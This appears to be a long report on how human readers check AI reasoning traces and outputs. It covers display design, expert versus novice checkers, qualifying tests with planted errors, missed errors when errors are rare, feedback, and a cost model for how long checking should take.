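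Showing a summary instead of the full trace gives people less to read, but the summary may leave out the faulty step. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people judged 56% of answers correctly with a summary and 60% with the full trace, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither result is far above the 50% that guessing would give.

Highlighting suits a team that has more traces than it can read, if a missed error would do limited harm. When every trace needs a careful check, plain text is safer unless the team's own test shows otherwise.

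An agent's display should list the assumptions it made and the information it looked for but couldn't find, with a link from each item to the full record. Participants in the agent studies valued the list of assumptions, and some used it to find errors. The display should not show a green tick merely because the agent reported success. It could leave the box empty until the reader has looked at the evidence, though nobody has yet tested whether that reduces misses. (Marks from a separate AI checker are a different kind of help, with risks of their own.)

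Before switching, a team should test the old and new displays on its own readers. The test needs at least about 120 faulty traces per display to detect a rise in missed errors as large as the one seen with highlights. The final agent study had 24 per display, so it could reveal only a very large difference. Readers should practise first, because several participants in that study found the new display hard to learn, and times from a first session may make it look slower than it would be after a week of use.

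## Choosing who does the checking

An expert's time usually costs more than a student's, so a team should know what the extra money buys. Experts could read faster, miss fewer errors, raise fewer false alarms, or better explain what is wrong. When researchers timed mathematicians and students on the same proofs, the mathematicians missed far fewer errors but read no faster.

### Mathematicians and students on the same proofs

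In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Inglis and Alcock had 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates judge six short proofs on a screen, with no time limit, while hidden cameras tracked their eyes. Three of the proofs contained clear mistakes, and the validity of the other three was debatable.

| Proof | Mathematicians who accepted it | Students who accepted it |
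|---|---|---|
| Three with clear mistakes | 0 of 36 judgements | 28 of 54 judgements |
| One that earlier researchers had called sound | 7 of 12 | 11 of 18 |
| One with an unexplained step | 5 of 12 | 4 of 18 |
| One with unstated assumptions | 6 of 12 | 11 of 18 |

The students accepted about half of the flawed proofs. The mathematicians accepted none, but they made only 36 judgements, so their true miss rate on such proofs could be as high as about 8%.

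Expertise did not clearly reduce false alarms. Five of the 12 mathematicians (42%) rejected the proof that earlier researchers had called sound, about the same share as the students (39%). One mathematician complained that the student who wrote it had most of the ingredients but hadn't put them in the right order.

Expertise did not save time either. Inglis and Alcock found no significant difference in total reading time between mathematicians and students. Judging by their figures, mathematicians spent roughly 13 minutes looking at the six proofs and students 11. Students spent 55% of their time on formulae, compared with 45% for mathematicians. The mathematicians' eyes moved between lines about 50% more often, mostly back and forth between neighbouring lines, which suggests they were checking whether each line followed from the one before.

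One of the flawed proofs relies on the claim that any number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. The number 9 is a counterexample, because its only prime factor is 3. The rest of the logic is correct, so a reader who checks only the algebra will find nothing wrong. All 12 mathematicians rejected this proof, but 8 of the 18 students accepted it.

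Students who reject a flawed proof may also do so for the wrong reason. *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (Weber, 2008) cites an earlier experiment in which 13 mathematics students read a flawed proof. Six rejected it, but only two of them for a legitimate mathematical reason. Someone who has to repair the reasoning would learn little from the other four.

### How experts fill gaps

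Experts don't examine every step closely. Weber asked eight mathematicians to think aloud while judging up to eight proofs in number theory, which was not the research field of any of them. They came across claims that they could have checked 225 times in total. In 122 cases they accepted the claim at once, without comment. In another 77 they were unsure at first but then persuaded themselves that the claim was right:

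| How they settled the doubt | Cases |
|---|---|
| A proof of their own | 15 |
| An informal argument | 33 |
| Examples alone | 19 |
| Other ways | 10 |

Some of the examples were poor tests. One mathematician was checking a step in a proof about numbers that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, and tried 8, which leaves no remainder.

Filling gaps in a trace from one's own knowledge is efficient, and the mathematicians' informal reasons were often good. But a reader who does this approves an argument that is partly their own. That may not matter if the team only wants to know whether the conclusion is true. It matters more if the trace has to convince someone who knows less, or if the AI system left out a step because it could not justify it.

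Experts can also notice the same gap and disagree about whether it is an error. One student's proof went straight from "n × n is a multiple of 3" to "n is a multiple of 3". This is true because 3 is prime, which the student didn't mention. All eight of Weber's mathematicians saw how to fill the gap. Five rejected the proof anyway, with some reservations, because they didn't know which theorems the student was allowed to assume.

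### Whether experts skim

The evidence that experts skim comes mostly from their own accounts. Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, cite a survey in which 92% of mathematicians agreed that they often skim a proof in a respected journal before reading it line by line. They then tracked the eyes of ten mathematicians as each read a research paper of 4 to 53 pages from their own field, which took between 17 and 65 minutes. None of the ten skimmed by the study's definition, which required a reader's attention to reach the last third of the paper within the first third of the reading time.

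These mathematicians were reading a paper to understand it, not to find errors. In the earlier experiment, though, mathematicians were checking proofs, and on average they first looked at the last line about halfway through. One said afterwards that she typically scans a proof before reading it closely, but her eye movements did not match this. A team that wants to know how its experts check traces should therefore record what they do as well as ask them.

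### Where experts disagree

Mathematicians agree about most ordinary proofs. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 of them whether five arguments qualified as proofs. They disagreed about two, one that relied on a computer and one that relied on a picture. The mathematicians regarded both as unusual and knew that others might judge them differently.

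Disagreement can be hard to resolve. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 mathematicians about one calculus proof and found substantial disagreement, with applied mathematicians more likely to accept the proof than pure mathematicians. Those who accepted it usually kept to their verdict even after reading an objection from other mathematicians, so they had not simply overlooked the problem. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians also judged identical arguments differently depending on whether a colleague or a student had supposedly written them.

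Experts who grade AI-written proofs disagree most about what went wrong. For *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level problems, several people independently graded the answers to 43 questions. Pairs of graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% on whether the solution contained incorrect logic. Some of these graders knew less about the problem than the person who would normally grade it, so the usual graders may be more reliable. In *GTBench* (2026), experts graded AI-written proofs in graph theory. Agreement within two pairs of these experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

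Experts are the better choice when a trace may contain clear mistakes that only someone with subject knowledge would recognise. They may still reach different verdicts, often because they disagree about how much an argument needs to explain. Writing rules for this costs less than paying for a third opinion on every trace.

### Planted errors in papers sent to journals

Experts miss many more errors in long documents than the mathematicians did in short proofs. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal (*What errors do peer reviewers detect?*). On average, reviewers reported 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so they missed about 70% of them.

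Reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. Some reviewers may see no need to list other errors after finding a fatal one, but that can't be the main reason errors went unreported. Reviewers most often caught a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection reported it, compared with less than 40% of the rest.

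Training reviewers helped only slightly. The trial randomly assigned reviewers to a face-to-face course, a self-taught package or no training. According to ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes changes in scientific publishing, both trained groups found significantly more major errors at first, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023) reviewed ten trials, only one of which measured error detection. Trained reviewers in that trial found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7, so training reduced the share of errors missed from 70% to 64%. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, has little confidence in the estimate.

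Checklists may help more than general training. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a report of a randomised trial. Each completed an online training module and then checked one manuscript with a tool that asked whether specific pieces of information were there, such as how the researchers had assigned patients to treatments. The tool also asked whether the main outcome in the manuscript matched the one registered in advance. Chauvin and colleagues compared the answers with the reports that the journals' usual reviewers had already written on the same manuscripts (d′ is calculated from the published rates):

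| | Junior researchers with the tool | Usual reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged incomplete information | 86% | 20% |
| Wrongly flagged complete information | 39% | 23% |
| d′ for incomplete information | 1.36 | −0.10 |
| Flagged a changed main outcome | 61% | 11% |
| Wrongly flagged an unchanged outcome | 23% | 2% |
| d′ for a changed outcome | 1.02 | 0.83 |

The comparison is unfair to the usual reviewers, because nobody had asked them about each item and the study counted their silence as approval. For changed outcomes, the two groups were about equally good at telling the cases apart, and most of the difference between them came from the junior researchers' greater willingness to object. The study also can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the training module.

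Even so, the junior researchers caught most of the missing information, which readers often overlook. A team could give them the checks that can be spelled out in a list and save its experts for questions that need subject knowledge, as Chauvin and colleagues propose. Someone would have to review the objections, because the rate of false alarms is high.

### Knowledge of the subject, skill at checking and experience with AI

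Subject knowledge alone is not enough. The doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages in the experiment by Biro and colleagues presumably knew the medicine, but they missed about as large a share of the errors as the BMJ's reviewers did, even though their texts were much shorter. Like the reviewers, the doctors had work to do besides looking for errors, in their case producing a reply.

Lack of knowledge is still a serious handicap. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) report in *Looks Fine to Me* that when a coding agent produced defective code that passed the supplied tests, beginners resolved 16.7% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

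The most useful explanation can also depend on what the reader knows. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who said they knew the answer judged most accurately when they saw no explanation (80%). Those who thought they might solve the problem did best with arguments for and against the AI's answer (64%), and those who couldn't solve it did best with the full trace (59%).

These results suggest hiring for subject knowledge and then testing skill at checking separately. Familiarity with AI tools is a poor substitute for either. Job titles and years of experience may not identify good checkers, so *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* suggests trying reviewers out on test manuscripts. The same approach works for people who check AI traces.

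### Qualifying readers with planted errors

A qualifying test follows the same principles as a test of displays, but it has to produce a separate result for each reader:

1. Take sound traces from ordinary work and plant one error in half of them, matching the AI system's usual mix of errors.
2. Have two experts check every trace independently. Remove any trace on which they still disagree after discussion, because a candidate shouldn't fail for taking one side of a reasonable dispute.
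3. Write down what counts as an error, including how much a trace may leave unexplained.
4. Let candidates practise on other traces and tell them what they got right and wrong.
5. Give the test under normal working conditions, and count a hit only when the candidate names the right step.
6. Set the pass marks for misses and false alarms before anyone takes the test.

Projects that grade AI-written proofs already do parts of this. In a pilot for *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), two experts independently graded 108 solutions, discussed their disagreements and refined the grading rules. In the main work, two experts independently graded more than 40% of the solutions and discussed any pair of grades that differed by more than one point on a 0-to-7 scale. *QEDBENCH* (2026) matched 48 experts to problems in areas where they had published. Two experts graded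 each solution where possible, and a third settled disagreements.

The more faulty traces a test contains, the more precisely it measures one person's miss rate. Suppose a team would accept a reader who misses 20% of errors but not one who misses 40%. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for a reader who misses 30% of the faulty traces, calculated with the exact binomial method that Chauvin and colleagues also used. The last two columns give the chances that the good reader (20%) and the poor reader (40%) would pass.

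| Faulty traces in the test | 95% interval for a reader who misses 30% | Most misses allowed | Reader with a true miss rate of 20% passes | Reader with a true miss rate of 40% passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7–65% | 2 | 68% | 17% |
| 20 | 12–54% | 5 | 80% | 13% |
| 50 | 18–45% | 14 | 94% | 5% |
| 100 | 21–40% | 29 | 99% | 1% |

Ten faulty traces are too few to test a reader, because even one who finds all ten errors could have a true miss rate of about 26%. Twenty are enough to screen out very poor readers, but a usable estimate of one reader's miss rate needs about 50, plus 50 sound traces to measure false alarms about as precisely. A team needs about 80 faulty traces to know the miss rate to within 10 percentage points. It can use fewer per person if it only wants the average for a group of readers.

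A test with 50 faulty and 50 sound traces takes just under two hours at 65 seconds per trace, the time that students took over short school problems. With 40-step traces, it takes about 14 hours at the 500 seconds per trace estimated earlier. Few candidates would finish a test that long, and fatigue would make the results misleading. The team could instead screen candidates with 20 faulty traces, then plant errors in the ordinary work of those who pass. At two planted errors a week, a reader would see another 50 faulty traces in about six months. The team should tell readers in advance that it will plant errors, and remove each one before anyone relies on the trace.

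Later results are also necessary because the best scores in a screening test are partly luck. If 20 candidates all have a true miss rate of 30% and each reads 20 faulty traces, there is a 90% chance that the top scorer will miss three or fewer, an apparent miss rate of 15% or less. A team that plans for a 15% miss rate will then get twice as many misses as it expects. It should estimate the miss rate only from traces the reader saw after being selected.

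A reader's qualification should expire. The benefit of training had faded within six months at the BMJ, and *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* cites evidence that reviewers' performance can decline over time. Readers should also requalify when the AI system changes, since a new model may make different errors.

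## Correcting for trust, expectation and fatigue

Half the traces in a reader's qualifying test are faulty. At work, the same reader may go days without encountering an error and come to expect the next trace to be sound. The miss rate from the test may therefore be too low to use for planning.

Research on visual search, in which people look for a target among similar objects, suggests how such an expectation causes misses. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading account, in which a searcher has one threshold for how much evidence they need to call something a target and another for how long they search before answering that there is none. A reader who expects no errors in the bakery trace might feel a slight doubt about "84 − 9 = 65" and let it pass, or might stop reading closely after step 1. Only stopping early shortens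 the check, so checking times reflect only part of the problem.

### Programmers who missed defects and felt confident

In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 programmers each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round the agent wrote one correct program, one with a visible defect that made the supplied checks fail, and one with a silent defect that did not. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. In one task, the program had to total each member's charges, and the silent defect was that it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

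Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high after failures as after successes (4.12 vs. 4.30 in the first round and 3.94 vs. 4.22 in the second).

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the task where they succeeded. A manager can therefore learn something from a reader who reports checking less carefully than usual.

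Few participants relied on the supplied checks alone. Most did some checking of their own, but it often failed to expose the defect:

| Stage reached | Cases, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Resolved it | 26 |

Participants resolved the other two defects without a targeted check. In 23 cases they ran only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. To expose the refund defect, they needed to charge a member, refund the same amount and see whether the total came to zero.

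A visible failure might make people more careful for a while. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive evidence that renewed care fades quickly.

Fading alone doesn't explain a rate as low as 9%, though. When the silent defect came before the visible failure in a round, participants resolved it 39% of the time, so if the benefit had only worn off, the rate should be about 39%. All 11 results behind the 9% also come from the same six people. The published figures disagree by one success, too. The overall rate after a visible failure is 40%, or 14 of 35, but the separate counts of 12 and 1 add up to 13. If the missing success belongs with the 11 results, their rate doubles to 18%. The result justifies testing for such an effect,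 but the size of the drop is too uncertain to use in planning.

### Whether more time finds more defects

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. The longer time could be a result of finding the defect, because someone who finds one then has to repair and retest the code. The difference therefore doesn't establish that readers should take longer. The published times cover whole tasks and don't show when people first noticed a defect.

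If time were what mattered most, people would have done best on the tasks where they spent longest. They did not:

| Task | Silent defects resolved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | 9 of 12 | 6.1 minutes |
| Tags | 6 of 12 | 10.1 minutes |
| Waitlist | 5 of 11 | 6.4 minutes |
| Equipment | 4 of 12 | 7.9 minutes |
| Attendance | 3 of 12 | 7.3 minutes |
| Conflicts | 1 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

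The correlation between time and success across the six tasks is about −0.4, which isn't evidence of a link with so few tasks. In the Conflicts task, the program wrongly merged two classes if one began at the moment the other ended. Participants spent nearly nine minutes on this task, but more time doesn't help someone who never thinks to test that case.

This comparison doesn't settle what happens within a single task, because the tasks differed in difficulty and in the time they required. Participants spent 62% of their time not typing when they resolved the defect and 43% when they missed it. Given the average times, those shares come to about 6.7 and 2.5 minutes, so roughly four of the five extra minutes passed without typing. Participants may have spent those minutes reading and thinking, but time not typing also includes any time spent waiting for the agent to repair the code.

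To find out whether time itself helps, a tester would have to assign it at random, for instance by locking the verdict button at first for some readers. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that a forced delay in visual search did not eliminate the extra misses of rare targets. A compulsory minimum time may make readers wait without helping them find more errors, but an unusually short check is still a good reason to have someone look at the trace again.

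### What a reasoning trace does to trust

An explanation can itself raise the expectation that an answer is right. Palod and colleagues showed five groups of 25 people an AI's answers to exam problems. Half the answers were wrong, and the groups saw different explanations alongside them, or none.

*False trust* is the share of accepted answers that are in fact wrong. The last column is calculated from the two acceptance rates.

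| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (miss rate) | False trust | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 |

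We can also calculate the miss rates from two other published figures, accuracy and recall (the share of right answers that people accepted). Because half the answers were wrong, the miss rate is 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy, which gives 55% with the trace, 53% with the answer alone and 47% with arguments on both sides. These figures don't match the table exactly, but in both sets the trace made almost no difference to the miss rate.

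The trace led people to accept more right answers. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary, which describes traces as persuasive but not informative, and arguments on both sides as the only thing that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Measured by d′, people shown the trace could tell them apart at least as well as people shown both arguments, though they leaned more towards acceptance (c was 0.39, against 0.19 with both arguments). Palod and colleagues also say that traces increased false trust compared with showing no explanation, yet the answer-only group had the highest false trust of all. They acknowledge this in a footnote and attribute it to the participants' limited knowledge of the subjects.

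Arguments on both sides may still be the best of the five, since they had the fewest misses. But each miss rate is based on only about 100 judgements, so the 7-point advantage over the answer alone has a margin of error of about 14 points.

Acceptance differed much more between readers who found the trace helpful and those who didn't. People rated the trace as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 56.5% of cases, and they accepted 87% of the answers in those cases, compared with 36% when they found it unhelpful. They were right less often when they found it helpful (56% against 67%). But they gave these ratings after their verdicts, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

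Other kinds of AI help can have a similarly lopsided effect. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly, but produced no reliable gain on questions the AI had got wrong.

### When errors are rare

Participants in these experiments encountered errors often. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that when Wolfe and colleagues (2005) reduced the share of simulated baggage scans containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%.

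Caruso and colleagues combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one but were still about as good at telling targets from other objects. The shift was not reliably smaller among professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, than among novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when striking results are easier to publish, so the true average shift may be smaller.

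These findings allow a rough correction to the miss rate from a balanced test. On the scale of the normal distribution, the change from 7% to 30% misses is a shift of 0.95, because z of 93% is 1.48 and z of 70% is 0.52. Take a reader who misses 20% of errors and raises false alarms on 20% of sound traces when half the traces are faulty. If this reader's threshold moves by the same amount at work, then:

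- errors caught: z(80%) − 0.95 = −0.11, which corresponds to 46%
- false alarms: z(20%) − 0.95 = −1.79, which corresponds to 4%

The miss rate rises from 20% to 54%, though the reader is as perceptive as before. The shift is taken from picture searches in which only 1% of the pictures had a target, so readers of traces may shift by more or less. A team that can't run a test with the real error share could at least check whether its plan would still work with a miss rate of 54%.

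*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) varied whether people saw the AI make one, three or five errors, then measured how much they bid to use it. The bids measured how willing people were to rely on the AI, but someone who relies on it less does not necessarily catch more of its mistakes. Experiments that vary an AI's record therefore don't always measure what a planner needs.

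Adding readers doesn't help if most of them miss the same errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed earlier experiments in which students classified pictures of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of them, and majority verdicts missed even more. A majority vote reduces misses only when individual readers catch more than half of the errors. If three readers independently miss 51.1% of errors, at least two of them will miss a given error 51.6% of the time.

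### Complacency and wandering attention

Trust also changes during a session. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that after about 20 minutes of monitoring an automated system, people noticed far fewer of its failures if its reliability had stayed constant than if it had varied. But when monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently under both conditions. A reader who checks traces while writing replies or fixing code may therefore miss more errors than one who only checks traces.

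People may miss many rare errors because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people searched 1,420 screens for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared on 10% of screens for some people and 50% for others. After one in four searches, people reported whether they had been thinking about the task. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses wandering accounted for most of the extra misses in the 10% group. Researchers can't assign people to lose concentration, so something else, such as tiredness, could have caused both the wandering and the misses.

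This explanation doesn't fit well with the results that Caruso and colleagues collected. If people had stopped paying attention, they should have become worse at telling targets from other objects, but on average they did not. The cause matters in practice because a team would restore readers' attention if it had lapsed, but change their expectations if those were the cause. Dewis and colleagues also found that people took longer over screens without a target when their minds had wandered, so a long checking time doesn't prove that someone read carefully.

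### Checking only when it seems worth the effort

Readers may also skip checks deliberately. Before their main study, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said that how much they checked depended on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the system. One described examining an AI's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

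Stopping before finding an error can look sensible to the reader. Suppose a reader has a 20% chance per minute of finding an error if there is one, and considers finding it worth 50 minutes of work. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as the reader thinks the chance of an undiscovered error is above 10%, since 10% × 20% × 50 minutes is one minute. The reader's estimate of that chance falls with every minute that turns up nothing.

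| Error share the reader expects | Minutes spent checking | Resulting miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 11% |
| 20% | 4 | 41% |
| 5% | 0 | 100% |

If finding an error is worth 500 minutes to a reader who expects errors in 5% of traces, that reader will check for 8 minutes and miss only 17% of the errors. An employer may well value finding an error that highly while the reader does not.

Some evidence fits this account. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that in visual search, people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal, although target frequency had a stronger effect than reward. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that explanations reduce over-reliance on AI when checking its output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

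The account doesn't explain why the programmers were so confident. Most of them thought checking was worthwhile but ran checks that could not have found the defect. Bigger rewards might just lead such people to run more of the same checks. They might do better if they had to write on the form which requirement the AI could have got wrong and what result would show it, though Dissanayake and colleagues did not test any such aid.

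### Planting errors in ordinary work

Becker and colleagues tested whether extra targets help people find rare ones. Students searched 250 screens for a letter that appeared on 10% of them. Mixing in 50 more screens with a known target, each followed by feedback, helped students find more of the ordinary targets without causing more false alarms. In a later version of the experiment, misses fell from 32% to 24%.

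The benefit did not extend to other targets. When students looked for two different letters and the extra screens contained only one, they got no better at finding the other. Eye-tracking suggested that this was because students looked first at objects resembling the letter they had met most often, rather than inspecting more of the screen. A team that plants only wrong sums may therefore train its readers to check sums and overlook missing steps.

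Planted errors also take time to read. The extra screens raised the share of screens with a target from 10% to 25%. To go from 5% to 25%, a team would have to add about 27 faulty traces for every 100 real ones, because (25% − 5%) ÷ (100% − 25%) is about 27%. If the team puts the errors into real traces instead, someone who reports the planted error may stop without checking the rest of the trace.

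A second reader may be as good a use of money as inserting test cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. The evidence on second readers is also mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback led people to find more of the rare targets, and these also increased false alarms.

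### Giving feedback

Feedback on ordinary work can make readers miss more errors. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, people became more reluctant to report rare targets when they were told after every search whether they had been right. When errors are rare, readers who get this feedback learn nearly every time that there was nothing to find.

Feedback on a more balanced set of cases works better. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 users of a medical labelling app. A third of the images came with feedback. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images without feedback for all users, but their share of the images with feedback was 20% for some users and 50% for others. Individuals in the 20% group missed roughly 35% to 40% of cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of healthy ones. Those in the 50% group missed fewer cancerous cells but raised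 more false alarms.

The balanced feedback also raised the overall share of cells shown to users that were cancerous, from 20% to 30%, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of showing more cancerous cells. The last experiment by Becker and colleagues suggests that the apparent frequency of targets matters more than the feedback itself.

Epping and colleagues also corrected people's judgements afterwards. Some users gave a probability instead of a yes or no, and the team adjusted these probabilities with a formula fitted to images whose answers it knew:

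ln[f ÷ (1 − f)] = α × ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] + β

Here p is the original probability, f is the corrected one, and α and β are the fitted numbers. If α and β are both 1, a probability of 30% becomes 54%, which changes the answer from "probably healthy" to "probably cancerous". Correcting each person's answers, averaging nine people per image and then correcting the average gave a miss rate of about 9% with about 3% false alarms, even with the 20% feedback. Majority votes among nine people who answered yes or no had a miss rate of 28%. Few teams can put nine readers on a trace, and the correction worked less well with smaller groups.

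Feedback may also teach people what to look for. The programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues saw their results after the first round, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. They did not check more often, and their average confidence hardly changed, but they produced evidence of the defect in 57% of cases, up from 42%. Every participant got the feedback, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement.

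### Judging first and taking breaks

*Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to decide before seeing it. A reader who writes down £25 before opening the bakery trace knows at once that £19 is wrong. But the reader then has to spend time solving the problem for every check, even when the trace is sound, and the method doesn't work for problems the reader can't solve. On a long trace, the reader could work out just one intermediate result beforehand, which takes less time but protects only that part.

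*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends such prior commitments, along with enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and monitoring of how long people spend on reviews. It draws these proposals from earlier research and does not test them. It also warns that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may change how they work just to score well on the measure. Early evidence suggests that people may dislike systems that stop them from relying too much on AI.

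The 20 minutes in the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues does not justify a general limit on session length, because the drop did not occur when people had only one task. A team can find its own limit by spreading planted errors evenly over a session and comparing early and late miss rates. It will need to pool results from many sessions to have enough planted errors in each part.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error could trigger a break or retraining. But one miss is weak evidence of fatigue. A reader who misses 30% of errors when fully alert will miss two in a row 9% of the time. Scheduled breaks avoid this problem because they don't depend on missed errors.

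## Setting a budget for human checking

Breaks, planted errors and feedback all take paid time, as does ordinary reading. To decide how long to spend reading a trace, a team has to compare the cost of reading with the harm from the errors that more reading would catch. A team that has timed its own readers can use a short formula to get a first estimate.

### The chance of finding an error in a given time

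Suppose a reader has the same chance of finding an error in every minute of searching, as long as it is an error they are able to recognise. The chance of having found it after t minutes is then:

D(t) = c × (1 − e^(−t/T))

Here c is the share of errors that this reader could find given unlimited time. The remaining share, 1 − c, consists of errors they would never find, such as a false theorem that they believe to be true. T is the search constant, which measures how slowly the reader works. After T minutes they have found 63% of the findable errors, and after 3T minutes 95%. The curve comes from 1940s search theory. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies it to people checking AI drafts, but assumes that c is 1, so that enough time would reveal every error.

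A timed test with planted errors supplies both numbers. Suppose readers search 200 faulty traces for eight minutes each. They find 101 errors in the first four minutes and another 37 in the next four. Under the formula, finds in successive periods of equal length fall by a constant factor, so:

- T = 4 ÷ ln(101 ÷ 37) = 4.0 minutes
- c = (101 ÷ 200) ÷ (1 − 37 ÷ 101) = 0.80

Readers have to keep searching until they find the error or time runs out. If they can stop once they judge the reasoning sound, the estimate of c will be too low.

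Small tests give very uncertain estimates. In the earlier example of ten readers with a limit of 300 seconds, five found the error in the first 150 seconds and one found it after that. The same calculation gives a T of 93 seconds and a c of 0.63, while a maximum-likelihood fit to the exact times gives a T of 180 seconds and a c of 0.74.

### How many minutes to spend

Let q be the error share, w the cost of a reader's minute, and V the cost of missing an error. V should be the extra cost of missing the error instead of catching it, so a team subtracts whatever the repair would have cost anyway. The expected cost per trace is:

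cost = w × t + q × V × [1 − D(t)]

One more minute of reading costs w and saves (qVc ÷ T) × e^(−t/T). Reading stops being worthwhile when the two are equal, which gives the best checking time:

t* = T × ln[qVc ÷ (wT)]

If qVc is no larger than wT, even the first minute costs more than it saves, and the cheapest policy is not to check.

Take invented values of $1,000 for V, $1 a minute for w, 0.8 for c and 4 minutes for T:

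| Error share | Minutes per trace | Errors found | Traces that pass with an error | Hours per 1,000 traces | Cost per trace with checking | Cost per trace without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.0 | 76% | 2.4% | 200 | $35.98 | $100 |
| 5% | 9.2 | 72% | 1.4% | 154 | $23.21 | $50 |
| 2% | 5.5 | 60% | 0.8% | 92 | $13.55 | $20 |
| 1% | 2.8 | 40% | 0.6% | 46 | $8.77 | $10 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 0.5% | 0 | $5.00 | $5 |

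When the AI system improves from 5% errors to 1%, the best checking time falls by more than two-thirds and readers catch a much smaller share of the errors. The share of traces that pass with an error also falls, but by a smaller proportion than the error rate. Whenever checking is worthwhile, that share equals q(1 − c) + wT ÷ V. The first part consists of errors the reader could never find, and the second, 0.4% in this example, consists of errors that aren't worth the time it would take to find them. Only the first part shrinks as the AI system gets better. If c is 1, the first part is zero, which gives Lijo's result that a better AI system makes the work faster without reducing the share of traces that pass with an error, until the system is so good that nobody should check it.

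Faster searching saves time but prevents fewer misses than wider knowledge does. At a 5% error share, halving T cuts the checking time from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 but lowers the share of traces that pass with an error only from 1.4% to 1.2%. Raising c from 0.8 to 0.9 adds half a minute of checking and lowers that share to 0.9%.

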